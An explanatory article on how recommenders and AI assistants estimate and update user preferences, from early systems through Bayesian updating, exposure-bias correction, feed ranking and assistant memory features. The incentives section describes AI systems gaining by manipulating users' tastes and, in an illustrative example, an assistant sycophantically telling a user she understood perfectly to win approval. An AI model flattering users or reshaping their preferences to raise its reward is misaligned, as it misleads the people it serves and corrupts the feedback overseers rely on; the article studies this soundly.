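# How interactive systems learn and update models of user preferences, and their incentives to shape those preferences

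## What a preference model is and what it learns from

A preference model is a computer system's stored estimate of what one person wants. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, products or posts someone sees, depend on such estimates, as do language model assistants that adapt to the person using them. The estimate may be numbers, such as a score for each topic, or text, such as a note that someone likes short answers. It may also be stored in the weights of a neural network, which are the values adjusted during training. The system uses the estimate to choose what to show or how to reply, records what the person does next, and revises the estimate.

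The system measures people's tastes by their reactions to things it has selected, and those things may change their tastes. The system also optimizes for a target, such as clicks or approval ratings, and some estimates of people's tastes may serve that target better than others.

Suppose a user named Ruth asks an assistant to explain how a heat pump works or why her mortgage rate went up. She usually wants a short explanation. The same assistant also recommends a few articles to her every morning. Her communication preferences concern how an answer is written, including its length, tone and directness, while her content preferences concern topics and sources. A system can serve one kind well and the other badly, and it can also confuse them. For example, if Ruth gives up halfway through a long article on pensions, she may dislike either the topic or the length.

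### Early systems

The cycle of guessing, trying and revising is older than the web. Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) described Grundy, a program that suggested novels. A new user typed a few words of self-description, each of which could trigger one or more stereotypes. These were sets of traits that Rich had written by hand, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. In a sample session, a man described himself as humorous, eccentric and Jewish, among other things. From "Jewish", Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion, and it offered a novel about a woman who nearly becomes a nun. He declined. Grundy then asked about its reasons for the suggestion one at a time, until he said he had no interest in the relationship of man to God. It corrected that entry and moved on to another book.

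Rich preferred inference to a long questionnaire because questionnaires annoy people and because psychological experiments suggested that people describe themselves unreliably. She watched 23 people use her program, Grundy. They called 72% of its suggestions good when it used the model (102 of 141) and 47% when it picked books at random (54 of 114). Some of this improvement may have come from how Grundy described the books rather than which books it chose. People called a book good if it sounded appealing from a short description. With the model on, Grundy described the features it predicted the person would like, but in the random condition it also picked at random which features to describe.

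Rich also noticed that Grundy's early inferences ended up counting for more than later ones because they shaped its later questions and suggestions, even though the program gave them no formal priority. Grundy modelled only taste in books. It did not vary its phrasing, because its sentence generator was too simple.

Collaborative filtering replaced the handwritten stereotypes with the reactions of other users. Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992) described Tapestry, an experimental mail system at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, in which people recorded their reactions to documents and others could use those reactions as filters. For instance, a reader could request every message in a busy newsgroup to which three trusted colleagues had replied. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, automated the choice of whom to trust. Readers rated news articles from 1 to 5, and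 the program predicted each reader's score for a new article from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. It also recorded reading times but did not yet use them in its predictions.

### What a system can observe

GroupLens thus collected both kinds of evidence that systems still use. Explicit feedback is what people say about their wishes, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or Ruth's instruction to keep it brief. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers those wishes, such as a click, a closed page or a follow-up message.

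Explicit feedback is fairly clear but very scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to interpret. As *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a person who never interacted with an item may never have seen it.

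Much of the implicit feedback in conversation consists of complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in about a hundred real chatbot conversations, counting as feedback any rephrased request, correction, bare statement that an answer was wrong, request for missing information, or praise. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Praise was rare and also misleading. In a second collection, from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to talk the model into breaking its rules, so a system that learned to repeat whatever drew praise there would learn to comply with such requests.

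Chang and colleagues looked for subtler signals. They paid crowd workers to question several chatbots while a website tracked their mouse and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. A model given only the text of two answers correctly predicted which one the worker preferred 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. That figure may be somewhat high because the researchers chose the most useful measurements using all the data, including the data they later tested on. The mouse also tracks the eyes well only when an answer is long enough to need scrolling. The recordings would therefore reveal less about someone like Ruth, who gets short answers and likes them, than about someone who scrolls through long ones.

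The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback also shifts as people learn how the systems work. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who deliberately change their behaviour to steer their feeds. If Ruth lingers on an article about Roman roads because she wants to see more like it, she is telling the system what to show her.

### Why behaviour is only indirect evidence

A system that could predict Ruth's every click would still have to work out what she wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos, eats them whenever they are in reach, and has kept the habit in check by buying only small bags. The pantry detects this eating and orders larger bags. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating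 far more Doritos than they want to. More data would only make the predictions more accurate. To infer what people want from their behaviour, a designer needs a theory of how wants produce behaviour, much as sonar needs physics to turn echo times into distances.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone does not determine their preferences. The paper represents the person's complete pattern of behaviour as a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy comes from a reward function R, which gives the value of each action to the person, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions, well or badly, so that p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows π perfectly, any reward function is compatible with it, because one possible planner outputs π whatever R is.

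Ruth closes long answers early. She may be acting on a preference for short ones, she may want thorough ones but lack the patience to read them, or she may have no preference and close windows out of habit. Each explanation can fit everything she does, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem either, because "wants X and pursues it competently" is hardly simpler than "wants the opposite of X and reliably gets it wrong". This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. The theorem does not make preference learning hopeless. People infer each other's wishes every day, and often agree, because they share assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Designers need to give a preference model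 assumptions of the same kind.

Instead of inferring what people want from their behaviour, a system can ask them. Their answers are called stated preferences. These have faults too, since people may answer dishonestly or be swayed by the wording of a question. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) report in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommenders have largely dropped stated preferences because they predict behaviour less well. Using that result to judge whether the statements were true would be close to circular, because it assumes that behaviour shows what people really want. Someone who says they want fewer Doritos and then eats the whole bag may still have told the truth, even though their statement predicted their behaviour badly.

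### The loop, and three ways it goes wrong

The assistant might start one turn of the loop with an estimate that Ruth probably likes short answers and possibly likes cycling. It chooses something to show or ask her, such as a three-sentence explanation and two cycling articles. It observes that she reads the explanation, opens one article and ignores the other. It then becomes more confident that she likes short answers and cycling, and uses the updated estimate to make its next choice.

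*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes the same cycle at the scale of a platform, in which user data train a model and the model's recommendations produce the next batch of data. The paper stresses that these data are observational, since they don't come from an experiment in which people saw a fair sample of what was available.

The choosing step needs a goal, which engineers usually supply as a reward, a number that training pushes the system to make as large as possible, such as clicks or approval ratings. The system's policy, like Ruth's, is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by letting the system act and receive rewards, then making the actions that led to high reward more likely. This kind of reward can bias the estimate of Ruth's preferences in three ways.

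**Selecting the evidence.** In the first week Ruth opens two articles about cycling. The assistant now predicts that she is most likely to open cycling articles, so it offers them most mornings. She would much prefer archaeology, but the assistant never shows her an archaeology article. Its estimate of her preferences is wrong because it is based only on her responses to the articles it showed her, even though the records are accurate and Ruth has not changed. This error is usually called exposure bias, and statisticians have ways to measure and partly correct it.

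A system can make its estimate of a person's preferences correct by changing the person. Suppose an assistant shows Ruth angry articles about housing policy for months because they draw more clicks than sober ones. She began with a mild curiosity about housing, but she comes to want the angry articles, so the assistant's estimate that she likes them is now correct.

Ruth usually wants short answers, but one evening she asks for a longer explanation of a tax form. The assistant keeps a user profile, the written notes that it carries from one conversation to the next, and adds a note that she prefers detailed explanations. Training has rewarded notes that lead to long conversations, and long answers keep her talking. The profile is now wrong, because her preference hasn't changed.

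The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Showing Ruth an occasional random article would uncover her interest in archaeology but do nothing about an acquired taste for anger. If she could correct her profile, she could fix the note about length, but she still wouldn't see the articles she had missed.

Of the three, changing the person is the hardest to judge, since people's tastes change all the time, often for the better. Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study it. Behaviour and preference cause each other, so a system that alters what people do may also alter what they want, even if its designers claim to influence only behaviour, which the researchers observe is a common defence. In their framework, preferences also depend on ability, because people tend to like what they find easy, and on the environment in which they choose, which a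 recommender partly controls.

The paper adds two ideas for distinguishing acceptable preference change from manipulation. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, Ruth may enjoy the angry articles but wish that she did not. Preference-change preferences are about how a preference develops. Ruth might welcome an interest in archaeology that grew out of a course she chose, but resent the same interest if a hidden technique had produced it. The paper proposes a research programme and contains no experiments. It makes a good case that recommenders could change preferences, but it does not measure how much any of them has done so.

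### Incentives, actions and intentions

All three of Ruth's misfortunes could happen without anyone intending them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward during training. The system has an influence incentive if changing a person, or the estimate of that person's preferences, would increase that reward. For example, if a taste for angry articles makes Ruth click more in the spring, a system rewarded for spring clicks has an incentive to give her that taste over the winter.

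A system with an incentive to change people's preferences may never act on it. It may have too little data to learn that changing people would improve its results, or training may settle on a decent policy that ignores the incentive. A system can also change people by accident, with no incentive to do so. Its behavior may also differ from what its designers intended. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait deliberately, which suggests that their ranking systems had been promoting material the companies did not want. A mathematical proof can establish that an incentive exists, but researchers have to test trained systems to learn whether they act on it, and study people to learn whether anyone changes as a result.

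The strength of a system's incentive to shape preferences depends partly on its optimisation horizon, the number of future steps of reward it takes into account. A myopic system counts only the present step, so in January it gains nothing from clicks Ruth will make in April, though it can still gain from showing her a misleading headline that day. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have considered longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, even though longer horizons make slow influence on users worthwhile. Myopia does not fully prevent such influence. If engineers repeatedly retrain a myopic system and keep whichever version earns most over several months, they may select for long-term influence even though no version plans for it.

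For assistants, the reward often comes from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train one model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then tune the assistant to score well on those predictions. Carroll and colleagues argue that this probably creates an incentive to win approval by any means that works, including sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. For example, Ruth explains heat pumps back to the assistant and gets it half right. The assistant tells her that she has understood perfectly, she gives the reply a thumbs-up, and the system records that she was satisfied.

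## Statistical methods for estimating and updating preferences

When an assistant offers Ruth a short and a long version of the same explanation, it needs a rule for turning her pick into an estimate. A common rule gives each option a hidden score and links the scores to her choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that Ruth prefers option A, here the short version, to option B, the long one, as P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)). The scores rA and rB represent how much she values each version, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, and if A leads by 3 it is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that would have made the recorded choices most probable.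 If Ruth takes the short version three times out of four, the best-fitting lead is about 1.1.

The formula is based on the assumption that people usually choose what they value more and make mistakes most often when the options are close in value. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption about mistakes is necessary. If this one is wrong, the scores can be wrong too. For example, if Ruth tends to choose whichever version appears first on the screen, and the assistant usually puts the short one first, the fitted scores will be higher for short answers, though she may not prefer them.

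### Counting choices and forgetting old ones

Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over all the possible values of a score, rather than a single best-fitting value, so they also represent how sure the system should be. They revise this distribution after each observation. For a choice between two options, the revision can be as simple as counting. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b), and adds one to a after each success and one to b after each failure. The distribution narrows as a + b grows.

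Suppose an assistant estimates the chance that Ruth picks a short answer. It starts from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After Ruth picks short answers eight times and long answers twice, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75.

Next she picks long answers five times in a row. The counts become 9 and 8, and the mean falls to 9/17, about 0.53. The assistant still slightly favours short answers because it weights a choice from months ago the same as one from this morning.

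One remedy is to shrink the old counts before adding each new observation. If the assistant multiplies both counts by 0.8, the first long choice turns 9 and 3 into 7.2 and 3.4. After the fifth long choice, the counts are about 2.9 and 4.3 and the mean is about 0.40, so the assistant now predicts that Ruth will want a long answer. In Russo and colleagues' version, the counts decay towards their starting values instead of towards zero, which gives a mean of about 0.42 here.

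Forgetting makes the estimate noisier. The latest choice counts as 1, the one before it as 0.8, the one before that as 0.64, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 5, so the assistant ends up with about five observations' worth of evidence, however long Ruth uses it. At that point, one choice of the long version would lower an estimate of 0.75 to 0.60. Even if Ruth's chance of picking the short version stayed at 75%, the estimate would typically vary between about 0.6 and 0.9.

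Discounting old data can follow from Bayes' rule itself. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) examines a model in which the quantity to be learned drifts a little at random in each period. Ordinary Bayesian updating in that model shrinks the weight of old data by a constant factor per period and pulls the estimate back towards its starting value when recent data are scarce. How much to discount old data therefore depends on how fast tastes change, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

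### Tastes that drift at different speeds

A model with a single forgetting rate treats a lasting change in taste and a temporary need the same way. Ruth's five long answers might reflect a lasting change, or she might have been filling in a tax return that week. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) addresses a version of this problem using more than 100 million dated film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers. Koren first tried discounting old ratings at various rates. Predictions improved as he weakened the discount and were best with no discount.

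This is consistent with the example of Ruth's answers, because her assistant was tracking one quantity for one person, whereas an old film rating also gives the system information about films. If many people loved the same two thrillers in 2001, that is still useful in 2005, even for customers whose tastes have changed. Koren concluded that a system should keep all the data and model the changes explicitly.

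He did so with matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers called factors. One factor might run from comedy to drama, while another might have no meaning anyone can name. To predict a rating, the program starts with a baseline. In Koren's example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the baseline for his rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The program then multiplies each of Joe's factors by the film's matching factor and adds the results to the baseline, so the predicted rating is higher when the film fits his tastes.

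Koren let each user factor change with time:

p(t) = p + α·d(t) + e(t)

Here p(t) is the factor's value on day t, and p is its stable part. The term α·d(t) describes gradual drift, where d(t) grows with the distance between day t and the average date of that person's ratings, and α sets the drift's direction and speed. The last term, e(t), adjusts for that one day, so it can account for an evening of unusual ratings without changing the estimate of lasting taste. The films' factors stay fixed because films don't change.

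The single-day adjustments were surprisingly useful. Koren first measured their effect in the baseline, where they describe how generously a person rates, not which films that person likes. The prediction error, roughly the typical miss in stars, was 0.9799 when the model allowed no changes over time. Allowing for changes in films' popularity and gradual drift in people's generosity lowered it to 0.9731, and adding the single-day terms lowered it to 0.9605. He suggested that these terms captured a person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household using the account, in which case they would not describe the account holder.

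With 10 time-varying factors per person, the full model had an error of 0.8971, slightly lower than the 0.9009 of ordinary factorisation with 200 fixed factors. The errors of all competitive methods on these data fell within a narrow range, so small differences matter. Koren also built a second kind of model, in which old ratings lose influence at a rate learned separately for each person, because some people are more consistent than others. He did not try to predict how anyone's taste would change, which he thought too difficult with so little data per person. Later researchers have trained models to do this.

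### Reading a sequence of actions

Many newer recommenders take a person's recent actions, in order, as direct input instead of summarising them in advance as a fixed set of factors. They usually use a transformer, the neural network design behind language models, which relates each item in a sequence to the others. A new click changes the input, so the next prediction can change immediately while the network's weights stay the same. Retraining, which happens less often, updates the weights.

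*Time Matters* (2025) defines short-term interests as those that change frequently, show in recent behaviour and often come from passing events such as a product release. Long-term interests shape a person's behaviour overall. A system that uses only a person's last few hundred actions will follow short-term interests well but may lose track of long-term ones. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *TransAct V2* that this narrows what people see and can create an echo chamber. For example, if someone spends a week reading about boilers, similar articles could fill their feed.

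Their system, which ranks posts on Pinterest's home page, draws on a history of around 10,000 saves, clicks and other deliberate actions, stretching back years. A transformer could not process the whole history quickly enough for every candidate post, so the system searches it for the actions most similar to each candidate, adds the most recent actions on any topic, and passes a few hundred in total to the transformer. When the candidate is an article about Roman roads, the system can retrieve an archaeology post that Ruth saved two years ago.

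Part of the training uses a formula closely related to the choice formula. The network learns to score the post a person engaged with next higher than other posts. With just one other post, the calculation is exactly the formula for P(A over B). Posts that the same person had seen and passed over worked better as comparisons than random posts from other users' histories.

*Beyond Item IDs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google short-video recommender with billions of users. One component reads a person's latest actions at the moment of each request, while a second processes thousands of older views outside the request's time limit. The second component stores each old video as a coarse category code, so it can distinguish building games from shooting games but keeps little of what made a particular video distinctive. In a live experiment, Google compared a version that read 2,000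 past views with an older one that read 800. The new version increased the company's measure of satisfied watch time by 1.42%. This gain can't be attributed entirely to the longer history, because the new version also had a larger network and used the category codes instead of video IDs.

### Why a system has to try things

Ruth's assistant missed her interest in archaeology because it never showed her an article on it. Suppose it estimates that she opens 60% of cycling articles, while its estimate for archaeology is still the starting value of 50%. If it always picks the topic with the highest estimate, its archaeology estimate will stay at 50%, even if she would open 90% of those articles.

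Computer scientists call a system greedy if it always chooses the option with the highest estimated success rate. Russo and colleagues simulated one with three options whose true success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In some runs, it tried the worst option first, succeeded twice, and stayed with it. As data accumulated, its estimate for that option became more certain and settled at the correct value of 0.7, but its estimates for the other two stayed at 0.5 because it never tried them.

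A simple remedy is to pick at random some of the time, but this wastes attempts on options that the system already has good reason to reject. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses experiments better. The system keeps a distribution for each option, such as the beta distribution for Ruth's answers. For each choice, it draws one random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw, so an option with a low average but a wide distribution will sometimes win.

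Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second and third have about the same average success rate, but Thompson sampling picks the third 18% of the time and the second almost never. It picks the first 82% of the time. These percentages match the probability, given the evidence so far, that each option is best.

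As the distributions narrow, the system gradually stops experimenting. That is fine if tastes are fixed, but a person can come to like something they once ignored. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) adds forgetting to Thompson sampling. At every step, its method discounts the counts for every option, including those the system did not pick. An option that the system hasn't tried for a while keeps roughly the same average, but its distribution widens, so the system eventually tries it again. An earlier method discounted only the option the system had just picked. If Ruth went on enjoying cycling while her interest in archaeology grew, that method could easily miss the change, because nothing would prompt it to try archaeology again.

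Exploration means that Ruth will see some articles she doesn't want. It also improves only the estimate of the outcome defined as success. If that outcome is a click, a Thompson sampler will efficiently learn which headlines Ruth clicks, including those she regrets clicking.

### Exposure bias and its correction

Even a system that tries every option will usually show some far more often than others. Suppose the assistant picks one article each morning for 100 mornings, from topic A with probability 0.9 and from topic B with probability 0.1.

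| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks | 27 | 4 |
| Clicks per showing | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Clicks divided by probability of showing | 30 | 40 |

Topic A has 27 clicks and topic B has 4, so a system that ranked topics by total clicks would keep showing mostly A. B has the higher click rate, but the evidence that users prefer it is weak, because four clicks in ten showings are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.74. A Thompson sampler that started from Beta(1, 1) for each topic would now pick B a little over three-quarters of the time.

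The last row applies the standard correction, inverse-propensity weighting. It divides each click by the propensity, which is the probability that the system would show the item. A click on B counts as 10 because the system had a one-in-ten chance of showing B. The totals, 30 and 40, estimate how many clicks each topic would have received if the assistant had shown it on all 100 mornings. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) proves that such estimates are right on average. A reaction observed with probability P and weighted by 1/P contributes, on average, P × 1/P = 1 times its true value.

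In this example the weights give the same answer as the simple click rates. They matter more when the probability of showing something varies with how busy Ruth is. Say she has 50 free mornings, when she would open half of the archaeology articles, and 50 busy ones, when she would open a tenth, so her average rate is 0.30. The assistant shows archaeology with probability 0.8 on free mornings and 0.2 on busy ones, and gets 20 clicks from 40 showings and 1 click from 10. The simple rate is 21/50, or 0.42, which is too high. The weighted total is 20/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 30 clicks over 100 mornings, which gives the correct 0.30.

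Ignoring the problem can make a worse recommender look better. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on partly artificial film data in which they knew every rating but revealed only about 5%, with high ratings more likely to appear, as happens on real sites. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook some four-star films for five-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, making the first set look better, because one-star ratings rarely appeared. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

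The correction fails completely for an option that the system never shows, because the option's propensity is zero and there are no clicks to weight. A greedy system always shows the option it ranks highest, so every other option has a propensity of zero. Statistical correction therefore depends on some randomness in what people see.

Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the assistant shows archaeology with probability 0.001, then over 100 mornings it will most likely never show it, and the estimate will be zero. If Ruth does see one such article and clicks, that click counts as 1,000. Dividing by 100 mornings gives an estimate of ten articles opened for every one shown, which is impossible. The estimate is still right on average, but no single estimate is useful. A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of mornings. This keeps the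 estimated rate at or below 100% and often reduces the noise, but introduces a small bias.

The correction also requires the probabilities, which are known if the system made the random choices itself. When people find items on their own, the designer has to estimate how likely they were to come across each one, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected result. Both processes can operate at once. According to Koren, the recommender's suggestions led to 60% of Netflix rentals, and customers found the rest some other way.

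Chen and colleagues point out that most of this work also assumes a person would rate a given item the same way when the system is used as in the data it learned from. Weighting can correct for the articles Ruth did not see. But if the articles she did see have changed what she likes, the corrected figures may accurately describe her old tastes but not her present ones.

### How LinkedIn ranks its feed

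LinkedIn's ranking system combines several of these methods. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes Feed SR, a transformer that now ranks most of the feed on a site with 1.2 billion members. Other programs first gather candidate posts, typically about 500 per request. For each post, Feed SR then predicts the probability of several actions, including a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time) and a like, comment or share. The system combines these probabilities using fixed weights, which reflect how much the company values a comment, for example, compared with a long dwell. It then ranks the posts by their combined scores and applies some further business rules.

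Feed SR bases its predictions on up to 1,000 of the posts a member saw most recently in the past year and what the member did with each. The engineers found that this raw history could replace about 80% of the hand-designed measurements in the previous system. It could not replace measurements of a post's popularity, because one member's history doesn't show how others are reacting to a new post. Adding a numerical summary of members' LinkedIn profiles noticeably improved predictions for those with fewer than ten recorded actions.

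The team also found a version of Koren's single-day effect. Someone who lingers on the first post of a visit is more likely to linger on the next few, perhaps because they have time to spare. During training, the model could use a member's reaction to one post to predict their reaction to another in the same visit, but those reactions are not yet available when it ranks posts for members. The team shuffled the posts within each visit so that the model could not rely on this shortcut.

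In live experiments, members with Feed SR spent 2.10% more time on the feed than those with the old system, and liked, commented or shared 3.52% more often. The gains were largest among the most active members, and new members showed no significant change. These figures measure engagement, so they can't show whether people found the feed more worthwhile.

LinkedIn updates its estimate of a member about once a day. It refreshes the stored histories and profile summaries daily, and it routinely trains its ranking models further each day on new data. The gains reported for Feed SR, however, come from a version without daily training. The team had so far tried daily training for Feed SR only on a small share of traffic, with promising results. New posts enter the system much faster. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its Feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026), which summarises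 a post by the company's engineers, reports that LinkedIn computes a numerical representation of each new post almost immediately. If Ruth became interested in pensions on Monday morning, new posts about pensions could be available to her within minutes, but the history that the ranker reads might not reflect her new interest until Tuesday.

*Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes daily retraining as typical of the industry, although many systems fetch a person's latest actions in real time while the model's weights stay fixed for the day. Feedback is slower when a model predicts behaviour further ahead. A prediction of how long someone will watch a streamer over the next week can't be checked until the week ends, so the newest complete training examples are always at least a week old. The paper proposes using provisional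 estimates, based on the first few days of viewing, until the full week's data is available.

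## How language-model assistants record and revise a user's preferences

A recommender picks from existing items, so it only needs a score for each one. A language-model assistant writes a new answer every time, and it can act on Ruth's taste for short answers in several ways. It can read about the preference in its prompt, the text a model receives before it starts writing. It can use stored numbers to decide what goes into the prompt. Its developers can also change the model itself so that it writes short answers for Ruth without a reminder. These options differ in how quickly the assistant can revise a preference and in whether Ruth can check it.

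| Where the preference sits | What the system stores | What changes it | How fast | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The messages so far | Each new message | At once, but only until the conversation ends | Yes |
| Written notes and summaries | Sentences about the person | The person's instructions, or a model that reads past chats | At once on request, later if automatic | Usually, though a summary may omit details |
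| Retrieved past exchanges | Old conversations and an index for searching them | Each new conversation | At the next search | The old chats, yes, but not always which ones the system used |
| Numerical user vector | A list of numbers | Ratings, or a reward estimated from the next message | After each turn or session | Not in a readable form |
| Personal reward model | A model that scores replies for that person | Choices between replies | When new choices arrive | Only through its scores |
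| Weights or activations | Adjusted weights, or a direction to add to the activations | Training, or comparisons of earlier replies | After the next training run or recalculation | No |

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every word.

### What users can see and edit in ChatGPT and Claude

The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude use written notes and past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings for ChatGPT. Saved memories are details a user has asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a diet. The chat history setting lets ChatGPT draw on other things the user has said, so a passing remark about liking Thai food may affect a later lunch suggestion. ChatGPT does not retain every detail from past chats, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always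 take into account.

ChatGPT also collects memories without being asked, through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". OpenAI rebuilt this system in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. In OpenAI's internal tests, its score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. A new summary page lets users review and correct what ChatGPT remembers. The page may not list every memory, according to an OpenAI FAQ cited in a forum reply in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*

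Removing a memory can take several steps. If Ruth wants ChatGPT to forget that she once asked for detailed explanations, OpenAI advises her to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any mention of it in the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files or connected apps. Deleting the chat alone may leave the memory in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Claude's memory became available to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. After each chat, Claude extracted details such as the person's job and preferred answer format, and added them to a running summary. Anthropic later moved users to a revised version of the memory feature. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can search old conversations on request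 and carry remembered details into new ones.

Users can currently view what Claude remembers by topic and edit or delete any of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs unless users turn them on. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* adds that Claude generates memories by default, and that users who switch this off can either pause the memory or erase it permanently. Each project, a workspace for related chats, has a separate memory, which Anthropic introduced partly to keep confidential discussions out of other work.

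### One full turn of a system with notes and vectors

The companies publish little about how their systems choose which memories to use. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, VARS, in enough detail to follow what it does in a single turn of conversation. VARS combines written notes with two numerical vectors per user, one for the long term and one for the current session.

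Suppose Ruth asks it why her heat pump is noisy at night. The system keeps her preferences on cards, each of which pairs a condition with an action, such as "when explaining a device, use three sentences". Preferences that apply everywhere go straight into the prompt, up to a limit of ten. For the others, the system compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It finds the 64 cards whose original messages were closest in meaning to Ruth's new question. A second model, called a reranker, then rates how relevant each card is, and the system adds a personal bonus:

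score = relevance + z · v

Here v is a list of 256 numbers describing the card, and z is a list of the same length describing Ruth. The system combines them as Koren's film model did with people and films, so the bonus is larger when a card fits her tastes. It calculates z as 2 × her long-term vector + 5 × her session vector. The three cards with the highest scores go into the prompt, and the chat model writes its answer.

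The system treats Ruth's next message as feedback and converts it into a reward, r, between −1 and 1, by looking for words such as "incorrect" and "redo" or "thanks" and "continue". If the message is on a very different topic from her last one, the system moves the reward closer to 0, because a change of topic reveals little about the previous answer.

A bad answer may have nothing to do with the choice of cards, so the system multiplies the reward by a number g between 0 and 1. If Ruth complains and none of the chosen cards was close to her question, the poor choice of cards is a likely cause, and g is 0.9. If she complains even though a relevant card was in the prompt, the chat model is more likely to be at fault, and g is 0.2. Each vector then changes by:

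η × g × (r − b) × (v_chosen − v_expected)

The learning rate η is 0.01 for the long-term vector and 0.05 for the session vector. The term b is a running average of Ruth's rewards, so thanks from someone who always says thank you count for little. The last bracket compares the cards used with the average of all the candidates, weighted by how likely the system was to choose each one. Both vectors move towards the kind of card the system used after an unusually good reward, and away from it after a bad one.

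Suppose Ruth writes "That's incorrect" when a relevant card was in the prompt, and her average reward is 0. Then g × (r − b) is −0.2. On a dimension where the chosen cards were 0.5 above the average, her long-term number falls by 0.001 and her session number by 0.005. The system multiplies the long-term number by 2 and the session number by 5, so the session change has 12.5 times as much effect on the next choice of cards. The session change fades by 10% a turn and disappears when the session ends.

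Meanwhile, a small model reads the recent messages and writes new cards. In tests it found 97.5% of the preferences a larger model had labelled, but only 37.7% of the preferences it extracted matched those labels. The designers accepted these errors because the reranker and vectors should keep irrelevant cards out of the prompt. But if Ruth could read her cards, she might find most of them wrong.

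Hao and colleagues tested VARS on 60 users simulated by a language model, each with 60 sessions of maths or programming. VARS completed 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.3% for the same chat model with no memory. It mainly saved users effort. They wrote 17% less than without memory and ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions instead of 29.2%. Retrieving cards without the vectors was worse than having no memory, with 52.0% of tasks completed and 44.3% of sessions running out of turns. The researchers suggest that too many loosely relevant preferences made the assistant hedge.

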